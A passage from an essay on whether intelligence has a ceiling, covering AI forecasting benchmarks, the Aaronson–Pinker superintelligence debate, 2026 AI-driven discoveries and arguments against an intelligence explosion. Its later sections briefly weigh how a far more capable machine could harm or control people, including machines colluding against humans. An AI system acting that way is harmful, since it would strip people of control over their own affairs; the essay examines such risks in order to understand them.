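In a third comparison, ForecastBench, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and an oracle who is always certain and always right scores 100 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event on a list of events that all happened. Each forecast would miss by 0.311, which gives a Brier score of 0.311², or about 0.097. By the same calculation, ordinary people's 62.8 corresponds to about 0.138.

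The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced the result in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The comparison is uncertain because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty, but Harford quotes its admission that the adjustment "grows less reliable over time".

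### Two readings of a tie

If people and machines are equally accurate, both may have reached the limit that the questions' irreducible uncertainty places on accuracy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or both may be far from it.

Suppose that a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 89% chance, and 89 of them happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.098, close to the superforecasters' result. If each event really had an 89% chance, given everything anyone could have found out, no mind could have expected to do better. But if evidence that nobody had put together showed in advance which 89 events would happen, a better mind could have scored 0. The forecaster's record is the same in both cases, and so is its perfect calibration.

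The bots and the Pros may have tied because the contest was held as the bots were passing the human level, rather than because both had reached the same limit. The bot team gained almost 20 points on the Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and summer 2026, and any forecaster that improves from below the human level to above it must match it at some point.

The machines may also be relying on human judgment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems on ForecastBench make their own forecasts or mostly copy prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. It cites a finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious because a system that copies people will level off near the human level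 even if much better forecasts are possible.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to this worry. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. On questions where they were shown a market price, none demonstrably beat that price after Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and 442 did worse than they would have by repeating it.

### What would separate the two readings

More questions would help show who is ahead. The margin of error in spring 2026 was about 3.6 points on 99 questions, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To detect a true gap of 0.26 points, Metaculus would need a margin about 14 times smaller, which would require roughly 19,000 questions, though a large gap would require far fewer.

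If machines forecast much better than the best people, the people were not near the limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed. Alexander calls their prediction "a great test case" and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. If the machines' performance levelled off, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have reached the limit or might only have run out of human judgment to copy.

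Another test is whether combining forecasts still improves them. Let *p* be the best possible probability for an event, *q* one member's forecast, and *m* the average of all the members' forecasts. Then

average of (*q* − *p*)² = (*m* − *p*)² + average of (*q* − *m*)²

The left side is the part of the members' Brier scores that better reasoning could remove. The last term measures how much they disagree, and anyone can calculate it without knowing *p*. If half of a group says 60% and the other half says 80%, the last term is 0.01, so their average score must be at least 0.01 worse than the best possible score, whatever *p* is.

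Forecasters who disagree can't all be at the limit. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while most teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is small enough to be partly luck, but we would expect a difference in this direction if single bots still had room to improve. Adding weak members makes a team worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08.

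Market prices already combine many people's opinions, so improving on them is stronger evidence that more accurate forecasts are possible. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that is less accurate than busy prediction markets. Yet combining its forecasts with the market price gives more accurate results than the price alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information missing from the price, so the market had not reached the limit of accuracy on those questions.

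This test can show that forecasters haven't reached the limit, but not that they have. If combining their forecasts stops helping, they may all be making the same mistake. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. The systems' answers were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. All three had presumably drawn on much of the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that theirs is the best forecast the evidence supports.

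Researchers can also measure how accuracy falls as the event gets further away. Even the best possible forecasts become less accurate further ahead, for world events as for weather, because more of what will decide the outcome has yet to happen. But if a new system were as accurate 300 days ahead as the best people are at 100 days, much of those people's uncertainty at 300 days must have been reducible. Sotala used the same reasoning to show that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. The questions in the spring 2026 tournament all had answers by May, so they provide little evidence about long-range forecasts.

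The way a forecaster's own probabilities change over time is also informative. Take the event with a 70% chance from the discussion of the Brier score, and suppose the instrument's reading arrives as news a month later. The forecast then rises to 90% two times in three, and falls to 30% otherwise. The average squared change is

⅔ × 0.2² + ⅓ × 0.4² = 0.08

which is exactly how much the expected score improves, from 0.21 to 0.13. The two figures match for anyone who makes full use of the information they have. If the changes are larger than the improvement, the forecaster is overreacting to news. If they are smaller, the forecaster isn't reacting enough. A forecaster can pass this check and still be unaware of important evidence, so failing it proves there is room to improve, but passing it doesn't prove there is none.

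The contests also leave out many kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that machines now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to find out how this success falls off on other kinds. One is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. How far it is possible to outperform people could differ between kinds of question.

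### Better than people at every estimate, and still wrong

A machine that clearly won all these contests might still be wrong often, but it could meet a standard that Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you in some field if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong.

Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence would not know the exact number, but we should not expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high. Any reasoning we could use to find the mistake would also be available to the superintelligence, which would already have corrected its estimate. The sun has roughly 10^57 hydrogen atoms, so an estimate accurate to one part in a trillion could still be off by 10^45, but we couldn't say whether it was too high or too low.

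More formally, let *X* be the true value and *E* the agent's estimate. The agent is efficient relative to you if

the average of *X* − *E*, given everything you know, is 0

Being efficient relative to other forecasters puts no limit on the size of a forecaster's errors. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is efficient relative to everyone, but learns nothing about how the next toss will land.

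The price of a heavily traded share is the nearest familiar case. Arbital points out that such prices can be badly wrong, since they sometimes change sharply, but that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of large American companies is mistaken. If an agent were efficient relative to all of humanity, we should be at least as sceptical of a person who claimed to improve on its estimates.

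Many human estimates fall short of this standard. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared a company's AI system with financial analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings, and the system won 40 times out of 50. A closer estimate must lie on the correct side of the one it beats, so if the system won by being closer, it correctly predicted the direction of the analysts' error at least 40 times. Tossing a coin would do that well in about one of every 84,000 sets of 50 tosses, although the odds are less extreme if the same economic news affected many of the companies.

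Prediction markets have had similar weaknesses. A founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The founder doesn't expect to repeat this, because the system has already taken most of the easy money and rivals now have similar systems. Trading on predictable errors tends to remove them, so market prices can approach efficiency without anyone knowing the future.

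The main objection to efficiency as a measure of intelligence is that efficiency depends on who is judging. A forecaster who gives every April day a 30% chance of rain may be efficient relative to someone who knows only the month, but not relative to someone who has seen that morning's satellite pictures. Arbital accepts this and makes a similar point about choices. An ordinary player can't find a better move than a modern chess program's, but a grandmaster with hours to think might.

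Efficiency is also hard to verify. One reliable way of predicting an agent's errors would disprove it, but many failed attempts to find one don't show that none exists. On ForecastBench, 527 forecasters did not demonstrably beat market prices, but this doesn't prove that those prices were efficient, and the Bridgewater result suggests that some market prices are not. For questions about 2040, there is no record to examine yet. Even if we confirmed that a machine was efficient relative to every human, a better machine might be able to predict its errors, so we still would not know how far it was from irreducible uncertainty.

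One commenter on Arbital's definition tries to prove that every superintelligence would be efficient. The commenter assumes that it would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than people at predicting its own errors, and concludes that people could never predict an error it had missed. The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. A machine could be far better than people at almost everything and still have a blind spot that people noticed.

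Another commenter replies that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency. A system that is smarter than people in some ways can be useful or dangerous long before it is better at every estimate. Neither the economic value of AI nor the problem of making it safe changes suddenly at that point.

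## Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Line (6) claims that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Whether that is true depends on whether intelligence has a ceiling, how far above humans the ceiling lies, and how fast machines could approach it. The ceiling could be just above the cleverest human or enormously higher, and machines could take a year or many centuries to get near it.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) published an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker finds most descriptions of artificial general intelligence either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, "a kind of omniscient, omnipotent, and clairvoyant power to solve any problem". He would define intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, can depend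 on whether the team wants to win or lose and whether it plays under professional or college rules. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He adds that no physical system has clairvoyant knowledge of its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap". He concludes that there will be "just better and better gadgets", with no omnipotent superintelligence and no existential threat.

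This comes close to line (6), because it draws a conclusion about danger from a limit on knowledge. Pinker is right about the limit, since Wolpert's theorem implies that no mind inside the world can know everything. But a gadget far better than people at nearly every task would be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if it were not clairvoyant.

Pinker's definition of intelligence is also close to Legg and Hutter's, except that theirs requires success in a *wide range* of environments. Pinker writes that no logician has described ideal general intelligence, but one commenter on the blog points out that AIXI is such a description. Another commenter, Andrew Gauthier, thinks Pinker confuses a strategy with the system that produces it. A strategy for professional basketball may fail in a college game, but the same player can learn to play in both kinds of game, and can also drive a car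 and empty a dishwasher.

Pinker expects some AI systems to cause mass unemployment, treat people unfairly or help swindlers, and he thinks each danger will need its own remedy, as falls, fires and drownings do. But he rejects the idea of a single system powerful enough to threaten everyone.

### A superintelligence with limits

Aaronson admits that he has no definition of superintelligence, so he gives the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein published the first theory in 1905 and completed the second in 1915. At the machine's speed, one year of thought takes about nine hours and ten years take less than four days.

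Such a machine could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, if thinking is a form of computation. Nobody has the data to do this, and Aaronson expects real AI systems to work differently. He uses the example only to show that something most people would call superintelligent is possible in principle.

Aaronson then adds simulations of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen, and Pinker. Each thinks a thousand times faster than the original and can work with thousands of sped-up copies of itself and the others. Aaronson expects these minds to quickly become the main intellectual force on earth, leaving people little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out.

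None of these minds would know the future. Like Solomonoff's learner, each would lose one bit on every toss of a fair coin, and none could predict when an iodine atom will decay. Aaronson's example is therefore compatible with line (5), the claim that intelligence has an upper limit, but contradicts line (6).

Pinker replies that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's judgment about quantum physics was poor, and in the early 1950s he thought that only a world government could keep humanity from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to such a government. Pinker doubts that anyone would call a machine superintelligent for giving such advice in seconds.

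This is a fair objection to the lone Einstein if superintelligence has to cover nearly every field. It is weaker against Aaronson's larger group, whose members are good at different things. It also has little bearing on how dangerous a machine could be, since, as the commenter Joshua Zelinsky observes, one that could not write novels or understand politics could still do enormous damage.

Pinker next objects that speed hardly helps with a search that grows exponentially, as the search for scientific theories must. Suppose a scientist tries theories one by one, and each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, a scientist who works a thousand times faster can search theories only ten bits longer in the same time. Progress therefore depends on knowing which theories to try.

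Aaronson calls this objection a "switcheroo". The simulated Einstein has the real one's talent for finding shortcuts and also runs faster.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis offers a better test of how much speed contributes. He imagines a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution, thinking a thousand times faster. The likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepts that a sped-up Einstein might have produced general relativity within a week, but doubts anyone can say how much more would have followed. Aaronson concedes that a thousand years might have added little, but calls this "a radical, non-obvious position". The real Einstein spent decades on an unsuccessful alternative to quantum mechanics, so more time does not guarantee more discoveries. A varied group of minds would be less likely to get stuck on the same problem.

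### Research that has to wait for experiments

Pinker's strongest argument is that science needs data as well as thought. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials take time, no matter how clever their planners are. He concludes, "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold."

Suppose a project takes 100 months, of which researchers spend 90 thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If they think a thousand times faster, the 90 months shrink to less than three days, but the experiments still take 10 months. The project now takes 10.09 months, so it goes about 9.9 times faster.

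In general, let *f* be the share of research time that experiments take, and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |
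| None | 1,000 | unlimited |

Pinker is therefore right that experiments can impose a severe limit. But a 9.9-fold speed-up would still fit a century of research into about ten years. If experiments take 10% of the time, a mind that thinks infinitely fast would speed up research only slightly more than one that thinks a thousand times as fast as Einstein. An upper limit on thinking speed would therefore make almost no difference to the pace of research in such a field.

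The formula assumes that faster thinkers run the same experiments, one after another, as slower ones. They might choose better experiments, run many at once, or get more out of old data. A commenter, Mateus Araújo, argues that the theory Einstein needed was in place by 1862, so a superintelligence could have discovered special relativity 43 years earlier. On the other hand, if thousands of fast minds all needed the same particle accelerator, they would have to take turns using it.

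Einstein could test general relativity against Mercury's orbit using old data, but even a faster Einstein would have had to wait for an eclipse to test its prediction about starlight. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a month's wait for a result would feel like 83 years.

### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Aaronson predicted in 2022 that by the end of the decade people would know much more about whether scaled-up language models could produce original proofs and scientific hypotheses. By September 2026, AI systems had produced both.

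The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents proved that it can. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid initially at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

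About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took another 17 hours to write and verify a version that a computer could check. If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in about 880,000 hours, or a century of uninterrupted work. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, assigned different versions of it to different groups of agents, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet, but they needed no laboratory, so *f* in the formula was close to zero.

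Mathematicians dispute the credit for this result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been applying the same unusual method, a smooth outside force, to the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that, according to Buckmaster, OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. Buckmaster had put drafts of their work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

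The dispute affects what the 88 hours measure. If the agents benefited from Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas, months of human thought also went into the result. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Even that could have helped, because it suggested that such problems were within reach.

The example of generating hypotheses comes from biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) describes how Claude agents found enzymes accompanied by repeated stretches of DNA. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, but in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. The search was fast because biologists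 had already collected the DNA. To learn the enzymes' function, researchers have to test hypotheses in a laboratory.

Here too, researchers dispute how much the AI did by itself. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its matching research with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction and that it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

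Protein design shows more precisely how laboratory work limits the gains. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 target proteins, which has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target. One version worked on nearly all the targets at once in 48 hours. Laboratory testing still takes weeks. Suppose a specialist needs eight weeks to design a protein and the laboratory needs three weeks to test it. Cutting the design time to two days makes that stage 28 times faster, but the whole project only 3.3 times faster.

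Better designs also reduce the number of tests needed. Typically 10–15% of designs work, so researchers test seven to ten for each success. When Claude concentrated on one target at a time, 35% worked, or about one success for every three tests. But for one target, a bacterial protein, the laboratory could not confirm that any of Claude's 90 designs worked, and nobody could have known that result for certain without testing them.

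Anthropic notes that most of the recent AI discoveries have come from fields where people can check results quickly. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), calls the gap between AI's computing abilities and physical laboratory work "a significant constraint". So Pinker's limit applies to much of biology, but it does little to prevent a sudden speed-up in mathematics, software and any other work that a computer can both do and check.

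### "Coherent" and "physically realizable"

The second round of the debate began with a question from the writer Sarah Constantin about *g*, the general factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Pinker defends the idea of *g*, and Constantin asked whether it might still make sense well beyond the highest level ever seen in humans, though not to infinity.

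In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker replies that *g* describes differences among people but does not explain how minds work. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but nobody can build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating the ratings. He adds that if superintelligence only meant a very high IQ score, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could beat people on parts of the tests.

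Pinker also says that superintelligence is incoherent, by which he means that it is not "physically realizable". People can define it and would recognise it if they saw it, but the same is true of a perpetual motion machine. He compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and great strength in one body, but no single kind of physiology produces them all, and larger doses of steroids will not turn an athlete into Superman.

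Aaronson thinks this confuses incoherence with impossibility. He calls something coherent if we could recognise it. By that definition, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. Aaronson had understood Pinker to say that nobody could recognise superintelligence, so he regards the new position as a major change. Pinker answers that he could also claim to recognise a square circle, by its four equal sides and its points all equally far from the centre. He says his real complaint is that the word "superintelligence" describes something people have imagined rather than any single thing in the world.

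Aaronson replies that this was once true of computers. A 19th-century sceptic could have asked why one device should let people talk to friends, play music, read books and do difficult calculations. Each task was indeed hard, but the sceptic would have been wrong to conclude that no device could do them all.

Setting aside the word "coherent" leaves a question about physics and engineering. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, and reliable knowledge of undetermined events would require information from the future, but no known law forbids a faster von Neumann. Heat engines are a better comparison than perpetual motion machines. Thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for heat engines, but steam engines that wasted about 99% of their fuel's energy were already useful enough to drain mines.

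Aaronson argues that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limit. The birth canal restricted their size, our ancestors had to carry them, and food was scarce. Evolution also didn't select for skill at advanced mathematics. These are good reasons to think greater intelligence is possible, but they don't show how much greater. Hutter's question of where humans lie on the scale of possible intelligence remains open, though the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence that greater mathematical ability is possible.

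Pinker's last argument is practical. He points out that nobody built the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people predicted in the 1960s, because they would have been very hard to make and hardly worth having, and that self-driving cars had taken much longer than he expected, despite huge investment. Aaronson says this is mostly a question of timescale. By this point, they disagree less about whether superintelligence is possible than about how soon anyone could build it and whether anyone would want to.

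### How far above humans the ceiling could lie

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay about low ceilings takes Aaronson's example further, imagining an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people could do together, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. In one year it would do as much thinking as today's eight billion people could do in about 125,000 years. It would also control trillions of robot bodies, which could run vast numbers of experiments at once. Such an AI still could not predict a pinball's path beyond 12 bounces, but it would be far more capable than a person.

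*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point. It says that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI may run into bottlenecks, but argues that there is no reason to expect these close to the human level. Human intelligence has many limits too, and people have still gone to the moon and far surpassed chimpanzees. The comparison shows that one limited mind can greatly outperform another, but not that an equally large gap is possible above humans. For that we need other evidence, such as Aaronson's points about the brain.

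The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that it is a mistake to picture minds as "above" or "below" ours. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in a single line. Squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects machines to be different from people rather than smarter overall, because engineers always face trade-offs and cannot make one design best at everything.

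Kelly is probably right that no single number can capture intelligence, but many comparisons don't need one. Suppose we score minds out of ten for memory, reasoning and planning. We can't easily rank a mind that scores 9, 3 and 3 against one that scores 3, 9 and 3, but a mind that scores 10 on all three is better than both. Trade-offs rule out such a mind only if existing minds are already as good as their circumstances allow. Modern laptops are lighter, faster and cheaper than the first portable computers because the early designs were far from the best possible.

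Kelly also argues that intelligence is probably finite, because temperature, speed and space are, and asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" But a finite limit could be far above the human level, just as the speed of light is about 24 million times that of the fastest sprinter. Kelly himself describes human intelligence as one very specific type, in a corner of the space of possible minds. If he is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that type to also be the best.

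Kelly is more persuasive when he criticizes what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He writes that cells cannot grow faster to suit an impatient researcher, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. The first claim agrees with the protein results. The second goes too far, because researchers can make discoveries in data they already have, as they did by searching the DNA databases.

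Whether a mind far above ours would be dangerous depends partly on its goals. Pinker objects that people imagine machines with an "alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson replies that a machine would only need goals that conflict with ours and the power to pursue them. People have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, usually because the animals were in the way or nobody cared enough to protect them.

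How dangerous a machine is also depends on whether others could resist it. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argues that clever people rarely gain unlimited power because others who are almost as clever stop them. Someone with no such rivals could control or harm other people while being far from omniscient. A bounded machine might therefore be fairly safe among many equally capable machines but very dangerous without them, although several machines could also work together against people.

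### How fast machines could get there

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that defenders have not given strong enough evidence for this claim, but his objections do not imply that it is physically impossible.

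This claim requires extremely fast growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level before 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that trends of this kind usually end early. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026, but the population is about eight billion.

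One of Thorstad's reasons to expect slower growth is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, and the remaining ones take more work. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved medicines in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put far more people and money into the research.

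Bottlenecks can slow self-improvement just as experiments slow science. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster (the limit in the 10% row of the table). An AI company that wants a better model may have to wait for chips, power stations and training runs.

Finally, extra computing power has often produced only modest gains. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. How modest the gains look depends partly on the scale used to measure them, since a steady rise in chess ratings takes a program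 from losing to every expert to beating them all.

These arguments make a sudden explosion less likely, but they give little evidence of how intelligent a system could eventually become. Aaronson's example doesn't require an explosion. If engineers could simulate Einstein at normal speed and computers then doubled in speed every two years, the simulation would reach a thousand times human speed in twenty years. It would take longer if hardware improves more slowly, as Thorstad expects. Running a thousand copies at once at normal speed would require only more computers, but they might not achieve as much as one Einstein thinking a thousand times faster.

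The speed of the approach matters for safety because if one system pulled far ahead within days, nobody could build a rival or react in time. Thorstad observes that slower progress would give other projects time to compete and people time to learn about the new systems. He concludes that anyone who expects a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion has to explain in much more detail how AI would cause the catastrophe. But more time helps only if people use it, because a machine that took thirty years to become far more capable than humans would be no weaker than one that took thirty days.
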